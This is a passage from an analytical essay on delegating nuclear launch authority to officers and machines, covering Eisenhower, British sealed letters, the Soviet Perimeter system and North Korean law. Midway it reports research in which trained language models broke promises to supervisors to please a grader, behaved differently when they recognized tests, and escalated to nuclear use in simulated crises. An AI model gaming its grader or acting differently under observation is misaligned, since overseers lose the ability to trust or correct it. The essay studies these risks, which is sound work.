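This weakens the argument from fine control. A president can write very precise conditions to guide officers who mean to follow them, but those conditions cannot stop an officer who does not. Precise wording also gives limited protection against honest mistakes of the kind McNamara feared. Eisenhower seems to have understood this, since he relied on a few senior officers whom he chose, briefed in person and trusted. Feaver and Geers think that risk tolerable only if the commanders act with complete integrity. LeMay's remarks in 1957 suggest that even a loyal officer could read a permission far more broadly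 than its author did.

Governments also have to decide how much to reveal about pre-delegation, since some disclosure helps deterrence but too much helps an adversary defeat the arrangement. American presidents told the public nothing. When the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater raised pre-delegation in the 1964 campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. According to the National Security Archive, Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record. A denied arrangement can still ensure retaliation, but it probably deters less than an acknowledged one.

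### Four questions for any arrangement

An instruction written in advance leads to nuclear use only if somebody has set a condition for it, the condition appears to hold, the means to fire are at hand, and nobody has withdrawn the instruction. Each of these can be in different hands, so there are four questions to ask:

1. Who wrote the condition?
2. Who or what judges that it is met?
3. Who or what can fire?
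4. Who can change or revoke the instruction, and until when?

The words "or what" cover devices. Feaver and Geers suggest that some cyberattacks may be too fast for any officer to respond to, so leaders would have to authorize an automated response.

Under Eisenhower's instructions, the president wrote or approved the conditions for using nuclear weapons, although war planners had prepared the strategic attack that might follow. The Authorizing Commander judged whether those conditions held. Eisenhower tried to narrow that judgement by requiring the commander to confirm an attack on the United States, through procedures the president had approved, before retaliating for it. The bomber and missile crews were able to fire and would do so on the commander's word.

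Formally, the president could revoke the authority at any time, and it lapsed as soon as contact was possible. But commanders could retaliate for an attack on the United States only when they could not reach the president, so by the time they used the authority, the president could no longer revoke it. Feaver and Geers also doubt that control would return smoothly to civilians in a fast-moving crisis.

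These answers suggest that an instruction delegates whatever its author leaves others to decide once the author can no longer intervene. Eisenhower left his commanders to determine whether the specified attack had happened and whether the president was out of reach, and then to choose whether to fire and at what. The old Furtherance orders also left them to determine those facts, but gave them very little choice about the response.

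### The British letters

The sealed letters on British submarines separate the finding from the choice more clearly. Gower describes two layers of protection against decapitation. In a crisis, the Prime Minister may name Nuclear Deputies. If the Prime Minister dies, they succeed only to the power to decide on nuclear use. If a strike has also killed the deputies or destroyed communications, the submarine's commanding officer turns to the letter. In the days of the bomber force, the last resort was the Royal Air Force officer commanding Strike Command.

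New Prime Ministers write their letters shortly after taking office, once the Cabinet Office has briefed them on the options. Forces News lists four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under American or Australian command. The list comes from press and broadcast reports rather than published documents. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked the Ministry of Defence about the options in July 2026, the ministry replied that it held no such information and that the Cabinet Office administers the letters. The government does not keep old letters.

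The Prime Minister decides what the letter orders but does not necessarily write the conditions for opening it. In 1983 these were in a separate letter from the head of the fleet, which the commander was to open after an evident nuclear attack on Britain, or if all British naval transmissions had stopped for four hours. Most details of today's checks are secret, but the commander must complete them without radioing for help, since a transmission could give away the submarine's position. Arms Control Wonk (2007) describes one of the last checks as several days without the *Today* programme on BBC Radio 4.

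The commander judges whether the condition holds and, with the crew, can fire. A Prime Minister can replace the letter, but the old one remains in force until the new one reaches the submarine, so after a change of government a commander at sea may still have a letter from someone who has left office. Once the Prime Minister and the deputies are dead, nobody can change the letter.

If the commander opens the letter and finds an order to retaliate, the Prime Minister has already chosen retaliation. But the Prime Minister has delegated the judgement that Britain has suffered a devastating strike, and no one else can check it. The Prime Minister also wrote the letter without knowing who would attack, perhaps years beforehand. Unless other guidance settles the matter, the commander must identify the attacker and pick targets, and Gower deduces that the information on board covers a wide range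 of adversaries.

| Instruction in the letter | What the commander must still settle | Who chooses whether to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | Whether the strike happened and, without other guidance, who was responsible | The Prime Minister |
| Do not retaliate | Whether the strike happened | The Prime Minister |
| Join an ally's command | Whether the strike happened and whether the ally can take command | Probably the ally |
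| Use your own judgement | Whether the strike happened, whether to fire, and at whom | The commander |

If the Prime Minister wrote "use your own judgement", the choice also passes to the commander. This goes further than anything in Eisenhower's instructions, which limited the targets and lapsed when a president or successor came back into contact. The submarine commander might have no government left to contact. This is still delegation rather than succession, because the commander does not become Prime Minister and gains power only over these weapons.

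The letter affects the commander's authority to act but not the crew's ability to do so. A Prime Minister can turn something close to a conditional order into almost complete delegation by changing one sentence, without changing the submarine, the crew or the procedure for opening the safe. Neither the commander nor an adversary can know which of the two the letter contains until someone opens it.

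## Automation as delegation to the machine

A British Prime Minister who writes "use your own judgement" leaves the choice to a submarine commander. If the safe held a computer instead of a letter, and the computer could launch the missiles, the Prime Minister would seem to have left the choice to a machine. Written out in steps, the argument for describing automation this way is:

1. To delegate is to transfer practical power to a subordinate element.
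2. An automated launch system holds practical power once someone switches it on.
3. A machine can be a subordinate element.
4. Therefore, a leader who automates a launch delegates to a machine.

Feaver defines delegation by what a subordinate can do in practice, so a machine's lack of legal authority does not matter. A launch system holds practical power only if it automates every step from sensor to missile. If crews must still turn keys, they can refuse, and a computer that sends the launch order is more like an officer who passes one on. A leader who could switch the system off has still delegated, just as Eisenhower had when he could revoke his instructions at any time. The system is meant for the period when nobody can reach the switch, and that is the period that matters.

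Writers who talk of delegating to machines mostly assume that a machine can be a subordinate element. James Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020), writes of "pre-delegating military force (or automating escalation) to machines", as if the two phrases meant the same thing. His worry starts from mission command, the military practice of relying on subordinates to use intuition, flexibility and empathy to carry out the spirit of an order when information is incomplete. Eisenhower relied on something similar when he wanted his commanders to agree on the letter and the spirit of his instructions. A machine built to pursue a fixed goal can follow only the letter of an order. In Johnson's example, an adversary makes a show of resolve while looking for a way out of the crisis, and an algorithm might interpret this as plain aggression.

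Johnson thinks commanders are unlikely to knowingly give machines authority over nuclear launches. He also suggests that an authoritarian government might automate its forces to keep control among a few trusted people, in which case automation would serve assertive control rather than delegation.

Feaver and Geers come close to the same argument when they discuss cyberattacks too fast for any officer to answer, where the counterpart of pre-delegated authority might be "the automated authority to respond". It is unclear whether they think automation replaces delegation or is a form of it, because they contrast the two but then remark that automated defence should be easy to pre-delegate. In their view, a program can block malicious data without establishing who sent it or why, while a counterattack would take human planning. They are therefore most comfortable with automated authority where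 the response requires the least judgment. Nuclear retaliation is a poor fit because it depends on knowing who attacked.

### From a landmine to a language model

On the reading that follows from Eisenhower's instructions and the British letters, an instruction delegates whatever its author leaves others to decide. A machine is then a subordinate element only if it settles something the leader did not settle in advance, meaning that it produces a verdict on a case to which nobody had fixed the answer. It need not be conscious to do this. A broader reading, on which every device that acts in a leader's absence is a subordinate element, would imply that soldiers delegate to landmines, and "delegation" would become too broad a term to be useful.

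A soldier who lays a landmine chooses the condition that triggers it, a certain weight on the plate, and the effect. The victim and the time depend on who walks there, not on the mine, which explodes in the same way under a soldier or a child. The soldier who laid it has therefore given up control without giving it to anyone.

Even less is left to decide when a leader sets a timer to launch a missile at six o'clock unless somebody cancels. This is a conditional order in which a clock replaces the unit that would have watched the time.

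A fixed sensor rule might launch the missiles if seismic sensors in five cities register strong shocks within ten minutes while the line to the capital is dead. Eisenhower's commanders had to decide whether the country was under attack, whereas the sensors only measure shocks. The leader has replaced the commander's judgment with a measurement and has accepted beforehand that whatever produces the measurement counts as an attack. If an earthquake satisfies the rule, the mistake is in the rule. An officer at the same console could at least look outside for other signs of an attack.

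A system with thousands of interacting rules is harder to classify. The rules people wrote determine what it will do in a given case, but perhaps nobody has worked that out. A reasonable position is that people have settled a case in advance if they chose a standard that they could read and apply to the case themselves. Large rule-based systems mostly pass this test, though reading and applying their rules takes effort. Requiring only that the answer was already fixed would be too generous, because the internal numbers of a trained program also fix its answers before a crisis begins. It would be too strict to require that somebody already knew the answer, because whoever writes even a simple rule will not have thought of every case.

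The test fails for a trained classifier, because nobody wrote the standard it applies. Training finds some pattern that separates the examples correctly, which may not be the pattern the engineers had in mind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of the disease. The risk would be high in nuclear warning. There are no real nuclear attacks to learn from, and Johnson expects that engineers would have to train such a classifier almost entirely on simulated data. It might then learn some quirk of the simulator.

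A leader who relies on a classifier lets it distinguish attacks from everything else in cases unlike its training examples. This delegation is real but narrow. If the leader has ordered a launch whenever the classifier's score passes a certain threshold, the decision to retaliate is still the leader's. The classifier's role resembles that of a submarine commander whose letter orders retaliation. Of the four questions to ask about any such arrangement, only who or what judges that the condition holds has a different answer for the classifier than for the sensor rule.

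A language-model agent instructed to retaliate in proportion against whoever destroyed the government would have to work out who that was, what would be proportionate, which targets to hit and when the evidence was good enough. Project Furtherance left American commanders with similar decisions after 1968. If that was delegation, it is hard to call giving the agent this instruction anything else.

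The degree of delegation also depends on how the technology is used, however. The same language model would have almost no discretion if it were used only to check whether a message contains a set phrase. The example is hypothetical. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now, and the progress they mention there is in cybersecurity.

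The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a leader delegates to a machine by giving it a learned standard or a loose instruction. A leader who sets a timer, or a rule that its writers could have applied by hand, has made a decision and postponed its effect.

### Whether a machine can disobey

One objection is that a machine, even the language-model agent, has no interests and so cannot disobey as an officer can. Theorists of delegation usually study a principal, who entrusts a task, and an agent, who carries it out and may have different aims and information. An officer may want to save the unit, avenge a dead family or avoid killing a million people. Much of nuclear command, including coded locks and the two-person rule, exists because officers might act against the leader's wishes. On this view, a machine can break down but has no reason to defy anybody, so a leader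 who automates a launch has removed the subordinate.

Part of this objection confuses what delegation is with why it is dangerous. Suppose Eisenhower had found a commander who wanted exactly what Eisenhower wanted in every situation. Giving that commander the power to retaliate would have been very safe, but it would still have been delegation, because the commander would have had to decide things that Eisenhower had not decided.

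The rest of the objection depends on whether machines lack anything like aims of their own. Timers and sensor rules plainly do, but this is less certain for trained systems, because training can produce aims and habits that nobody specified.

The best recent evidence comes from Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

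The researchers therefore created a conflict. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then worked on a coding problem in which they had to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the task.

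The models were unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a training run aimed at capabilities. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Sensitivity to the grader had grown during training, although no one had asked for it. The team found a similar trend in trivial coding style choices, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. Later versions leaned further towards the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership.

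These versions had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the mainly coding tasks they tested. The experiment does not establish that a model has interests, in the sense that things can go well or badly for it, but it does show something that works like an aim. When the model's beliefs about the grader changed, its behaviour changed to match, even where that meant going against its developers, whereas a faulty relay does not adjust its failures to suit a third party.

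Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking models to go wrong when oversight is absent, flawed or without leverage. For nuclear command, this is the most worrying feature of such models, because a launch system meant for use after decapitation would operate with no overseers at all. Peacetime exercises would do little to reveal the problem, since a model that aims to satisfy its graders would do well in them. Officers who behave well in drills can also act differently in war, but leaders have long experience of what officers tend to want.

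### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test what language models choose when given a nuclear decision in a game. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues put agents based on five models through a simulated crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the agents picked from 27 prepared options over 14 simulated days. All the models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. According to Stanford HAI, the worst was the only one whose developers had not trained it on human feedback.

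Three studies from 2026 go further. *AI Arms and Influence*, by Payne, had models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers through whole crises. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, by League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a similar game with looser rules. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, asked models a very large number of separate multiple-choice questions.

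| Study | Models | Size | Nuclear escalation | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games; threats of strategic strikes in 76% | None |
| League and Dawson | Not named | Three set-ups, a few runs each | No nuclear attacks until one side had a fixed goal | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, from American and Chinese developers | 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers | Nuclear threat or use in 8% to 23% of escalation answers, depending on the model; use alone under 2% | None |

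In each turn of Payne's games, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Models often used tactical weapons, but only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 also reached that level twice, because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents. No model used any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

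In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain some of the change. Still, a leader who had watched only the games without a deadline would have been badly misled about what the model would do.

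League and Dawson expected the same kind of escalation but at first did not find it. Their models set their own goals and could make any move. In a border dispute between two nuclear powers, the models repeatedly avoided escalation, even after the researchers gave one side additional tactical weapons. When the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes more from the goals in a game than from the models. They admit that a few runs cannot establish this, and that they do not know whether the early games stayed peaceful because the models had no fixed goals or because they could make any move.

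Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead attribute the escalation to the published writing on nuclear strategy that models learn from, which covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat or ending a war. If they are right, a model's readiness to escalate is a good example of a habit nobody wrote down as a rule. If League and Dawson are right, more of the responsibility lies with whoever sets the goal. Even then, the model makes an important decision, because "Resolve the dispute on your terms" does not mention nuclear weapons, and the models chose them as the means.

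The results from Jensen and colleagues look much milder than Payne's, partly because a crisis can't build up over many turns in a single question. Their most useful finding for delegation is that the models often answered inconsistently. They put every prompt to each model five times, with the options in a random order. On escalation prompts, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers had left some randomness in how the models produced text, and reducing it would presumably have made the answers more consistent, but a leader would still not have decided what those answers should be.

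Details that a leader might overlook also changed the models' answers. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though Jensen and colleagues note that real differences in doctrine could justify some of the gap. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

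The three studies from 2026 had no human players, so they do not show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. The nearest comparison is a 2024 wargame experiment between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues report that models' responses in it could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts. Payne points out that the rates of nuclear use in his study are very high by historical standards, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But League and Dawson observe that games push human players towards action too, so a fair comparison would need people playing the same game.

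If a model in simulations like these answers the same question differently on different occasions, whoever installed it cannot have settled the answer in advance. The simulations can also show what influences the choice, such as a deadline, a goal or a language. They cannot measure how much power a leader has handed over, because the models have none. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". How much power a leader really transferred would depend on what the machine was connected to, whether crews could refuse, and who could turn it off.

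Good behaviour in a game is also weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Starting a nuclear war in a game is a reason to keep a model away from the missiles, but avoiding war in one game doesn't show that the model would avoid it elsewhere. Some models in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues recognized that they were being tested and chose their answers accordingly. Jensen and colleagues add that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare model they questioned. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, accepts wargames as stress tests but not as safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

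### Who answers for the launch

A court can question and punish an officer who fires without good reason, and the officer's own conscience can prevent a launch even when the instructions permit one. Neither safeguard applies to a machine, so it may seem that nobody can really delegate to one. On this view, delegating a task means entrusting it, and a leader can entrust a task only to someone who can be held accountable for it.

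Johnson fears that relying on machines could lead people to abandon their moral responsibility, intentionally or not. The ethicists he cites want any machine in a moral role to deliberate carefully and to simulate human emotions reliably, above all empathy. That might produce better decisions, but it would not make the machine answerable, because there would still be nobody to punish.

Yet delegation in Feaver's sense cannot require answerability. His concept is about practical power, and the always/never dilemma concerns who or what can fire, regardless of what a court might do later. Punishment is also least credible in the situations for which leaders pre-delegate. A British commander who opens the Prime Minister's letter holds delegated power even though there may be no government left to hold a trial.

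Conscience is a more serious difference between officers and machines, since it affects what an officer does even without the threat of a court. It can make an officer doubt a false alarm, which helps with "never", or refuse a genuine order, which hurts "always". A leader might automate a launch to remove the risk of refusal. It would be strange to conclude that this leader had delegated less than one who trusted an officer, since the machine has the same power and cannot reconsider.

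Leaders can also question an officer before handing over power. They can question a language model too, but its answers are weaker evidence. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on a belief it never states, and that its written reasoning often does not match what it then does.

People can therefore give power to a machine while remaining responsible for its use. Matlin lists "decision laundering" among the ways wargames with language models go wrong. The term would also describe a government blaming a machine for a launch after its own people had chosen the examples, the threshold and the instructions.

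## Automatic retaliation systems and the threats they support

As far as outsiders know, only the Soviet Union has used a machine to determine whether a nuclear attack had cut off the country's leaders. It called the system Perimeter, also widely known as the Dead Hand. According to an essay in West Hawaii Today (2012), Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, took over the troubled project and made it work. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985.

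Perimeter was a backup for the central command post near Moscow that normally relays orders to Russia's land-based missiles. The post is in a bunker 30 metres underground, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2020). An American strike might have destroyed both the post and the people whose orders it relayed.

### How Perimeter worked

According to *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), Soviet leaders did not run the system in peacetime and would activate it only if they feared losing the ability to command their forces. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors then monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* (Beudot) lists light instead of radiation. In both accounts, the sensors measured several effects that a natural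 event would rarely produce together. An earthquake, for instance, shakes the ground but produces no flash or blast wave.

According to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a hobbyists' page that seems to follow a 2009 article in *Wired*, the system tested its links to the war room of the General Staff, the Soviet military high command, if its sensors registered an explosion. A working link meant that officials who could order a counterattack were probably alive. In that case, the system shut down if no further signs of attack appeared for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour. If the links were dead, launch authority bypassed the normal chain of command and went to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

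According to Beudot, that bunker held three officers. They controlled command missiles, which would have flown some thirty miles up and broadcast launch codes to every surviving intercontinental missile. Those missiles would have launched even if their own crews were dead. An American launch order still needs at least two crews in a squadron to turn their keys, but in the Soviet case nobody further down could have refused. A very small group would have been able to use what remained of the land-based force.

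Perimeter as a whole therefore does not fit either of Feaver's types, although its separate steps are easier to classify:

| Step | Who or what carried it out | Kind of command |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the system on in a crisis | Soviet leaders | Assertive |
| Detect an explosion and test the links | Sensors and a computer with written rules | Automated |
| Fire the command missiles | Duty officers in the bunker | Delegative |
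| Launch the surviving missiles | Radio signals from the command missiles | Automated |

The four questions about any instruction written in advance also have different answers for Perimeter. Designers and military staff presumably drafted the condition, and the leaders adopted it when they switched the system on. The machine determined whether the condition was met, and the duty officers could fire. The leaders could withdraw the instruction for as long as they could still reach the system. Eisenhower's commanders had to judge for themselves whether the president was out of reach, whereas Perimeter treated a dead communications line as loss of contact with the leaders.

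Soviet leaders had decided in advance what would count as an attack, so they delegated little to the computer, which applied something close to a fixed rule to sensor readings. But they had not decided what the officers would do. Schwartz and Horowitz write that launch authority passed to the bunker, which suggests that the officers had a choice. If standing orders required them to launch, their position was closer to that of a British commander whose letter says "retaliate", though they could have disobeyed in either case.

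### What historians and former officers dispute

Writers disagree about whether people had any part in the process once Perimeter was on. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a system that would have launched all the remaining missiles when it detected flashes and a surge of radioactivity. Lowther and McGiffin quote the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), in which Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" after the leaders gave the order. But Hoffman also describes the duty officers and reports that the Soviets considered and rejected a version without them. When American researchers interviewed former Soviet officials in the early 1990s, some remembered a trigger that needed no people, while others remembered only a proposal for one, which senior officers had turned down.

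The version with officers in the bunker is more credible, mainly because Yarynich, who had worked on the system, described it that way. However, several of the best-known accounts rely on him, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Yarynich also told *Wired* that Perimeter could restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who might otherwise have felt forced to launch on an uncertain warning, before the missiles landed, could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. This is a serious argument for the system on the "never" side of the always/never dilemma, but it has to be weighed against the chance that the sensors and links would fail together during a crisis and that frightened officers would believe the false signals.

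Outsiders know even less about Perimeter today. Reader Supported News reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on "combat duty". Colonel General Viktor Yesin, who commanded those forces in the 1990s, later said it was working and had been improved, according to Lowther and McGiffin. Such remarks benefit Russia whether or not they are true, because they discourage a decapitation strike. They also leave open whether the system still needs officers to launch the missiles after its sensors detect an attack.

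### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, both specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in 2019 that the United States might need its own automated response system. They worried more about the president running out of time than about the president being dead, and thought a president might have six minutes at most to decide. Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and some can manoeuvre. Cruise missiles that are hard for radar to detect might destroy parts of the American command system before anyone noticed them.

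Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would detect the attack, pick the appropriate response from the approved options and direct the forces. They write that this would go much further than Perimeter, since "the system itself would determine the response based on its own assessment".

Lowther and McGiffin's proposal would lose two of Perimeter's safeguards. They mention no officers in a bunker who could refuse to launch. The Soviet practice of leaving the system off in peacetime would also be hard to copy, because a system that protects against a surprise attack with six minutes' warning has to be on already when the attack comes. The president would still have chosen the options in advance, but a machine-learning program would classify the attack and match a response to it, which would delegate more to the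 machine than Perimeter did.

It is unclear how firmly Lowther and McGiffin meant the proposal. The same article sets out three alternatives: a force better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on warning, and weapons close to an adversary's borders that would leave it equally short of time. They concede that artificial intelligence has failed often, and suggest that it may be best at helping people detect attacks and choose among plans. When critics responded, Lowther protested in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that the argument was far more nuanced than the article's provocative title. But the two later returned to the idea in another article, which *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites as part of the same case for an American dead hand.

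The replies were mostly hostile. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the plan as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, wanted the dead hand to "remain a dead issue".

False alarms are the most obvious danger. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack that was not happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a computer error and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. A system that detects, chooses and directs by itself has no one in Petrov's position to question a warning. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that keeping a person in that position may not be enough, because people tend to trust a computer's conclusions too much.

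The Soviet Union also had a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness. Schwartz and Horowitz link its bias to the war scare later in 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. A more capable program could be biased in the same way. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that such a program could not learn nuclear war through repeated play, as another program learned the board game Go.

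An adversary might also interfere with the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which some teams of officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command network. Many did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the teams with this ability launched a nuclear attack. An automated system meant to deter a first strike by guaranteeing retaliation might therefore make one more likely.

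Speed is also a doubtful remedy for the problem Lowther and McGiffin describe. Launching within six minutes would only save American weapons that might otherwise be destroyed on the ground, and missile submarines at sea are much less exposed to that danger. Lowther and McGiffin object to relying on a force that can survive a first strike because many Americans would die before it retaliated. But a fast launch would not stop the incoming warheads, so their own system could save those people only by deterring the attack, which a survivable force would also do.

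### "Automatically" in North Korean law

North Korea's parliament passed a law on its nuclear forces on 8 September 2022, by a unanimous vote according to IFANS's *DPRK’s Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*. Under one clause, if an attack endangers the command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", in the state news agency's English version reproduced in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* adds that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance".

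The wording does not require a machine, although it sounds like a North Korean version of Perimeter. "Automatically" can mean that nobody has to make a further decision, as when an American vice president automatically becomes president on the president's death. The advance plan could consist of standing orders for missile units to fire if they lose contact with Pyongyang or learn that Kim Jong Un is dead.

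The condition also suggests that people would make the decision. A sensor can register an explosion or a dead line, but whether a command system is "in danger" is a matter of judgement. A cyberattack or enemy troops near a bunker might qualify. The clause also covers a system that is still working, so officers with such orders might fire while Kim was alive and able to command.

Standing orders would also explain how the clause is compatible with the provision that gives Kim sole authority over nuclear use. Kim would have decided in advance, leaving officers to judge whether the condition held. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* notes that the 2022 law also created a state nuclear forces command organization to assist Kim, but describes its likely role as very nominal.

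In May 2026, The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* quoted a seemingly new rule on automatic retaliation whose wording is almost identical to the 2022 clause. The historian Andrei Lankov told the newspaper that the rule might have been policy before, but American and Israeli strikes on Iran's leadership had been "the wake-up call".

North Korea's parliament amended the constitution on 23 March 2026, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026). South Korea released a text of the revised constitution in May, and *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that North Korea published its own in November. In the translation in *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026), Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces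 to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim Jong Un, and allows him to delegate the power to use them to the state nuclear command organization.

The Institute for the Study of War treats this as North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation. But 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it is highly probable that the article only makes existing plans public, and that the 2022 law already devolved authority. Both views can be right if the clause in the 2022 law meant standing orders, because North Korea would then have practiced delegation before mentioning it. 38 North describes the power as one for a counterstrike in a crisis, but the translated sentence contains no such limit.

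Article 89 strengthens the case that "automatically" refers to officers. The command organization consists of people, and a ruler whose machines could retaliate on their own would have less need to authorize people to do so. This is not conclusive, since a ruler who distrusted those people might also want a machine, but neither 38 North nor the Institute for the Study of War mentions such a machine.

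Even as an arrangement among officers, the article leaves much open. A strike that killed Kim could also kill the members of the command organization. The Institute for the Study of War warns that mobile missile units hiding in remote areas may lose contact with all their superiors, and that permission to delegate is probably not enough to solve this. Like the 2022 law, the article does not specify whether missile crews would have the means to fire.

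### Automation as a threat

Soviet planners wanted to ensure retaliation even if their leaders were killed. Schwartz and Horowitz examined whether an aggressor could instead use automation for nuclear blackmail. Such threats are hard to believe when the target has nuclear weapons to retaliate with, because carrying them out could lead to the destruction of the aggressor's own country.

The economist Thomas Schelling compared these contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that automating a nuclear threat might work the same way. A leader may lose nerve at the last moment, but a computer will carry out the threat regardless of the consequences unless someone has programmed it to take them into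 account.

They tested this in three survey experiments, and registered their predictions before collecting the data. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, with Vladimir Putin still in power. Everyone first read a vague warning from Putin telling NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, and then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had done so.

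In one version of the explicit threat, Russia's military had its orders but people remained in control. In the other, artificial intelligence would launch a weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed the threat in both versions, which in the automated one meant confirming that the system was already on.

In the 2023 study of the public, respondents also read that either Putin or "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz removed those sentences from the later studies because a real system might well include an override and because they wanted a harder test. Members of the public each read one of the explicit threats. Schwartz and Horowitz had the MPs read both, in random order, to learn more from a small sample.

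The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control:

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | About 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Opposition to crossing the line | Higher; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | No significant difference | Higher; support about 9 points lower |
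| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

Schwartz and Horowitz fairly call their evidence on automation "somewhat inconsistent". The public consistently found the automated threat more believable, but it made them clearly more willing to back down in only one of the two studies. The MPs were more willing to back down, by only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, although they did not find the threat more believable. The significance tests for the MPs also appear to be one-sided, which means they cover only differences in the predicted direction and make it easier for a small effect to count as significant.

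Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write, without separating the samples, that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This overstates the result for the MPs, whose views matter most because they influence policy more directly.

The contrast between explicit and vague threats was more consistent. In the 2023 study, 35% of respondents thought Russian nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, since they increased public support for military spending and reduced support for giving up Britain's own nuclear weapons.

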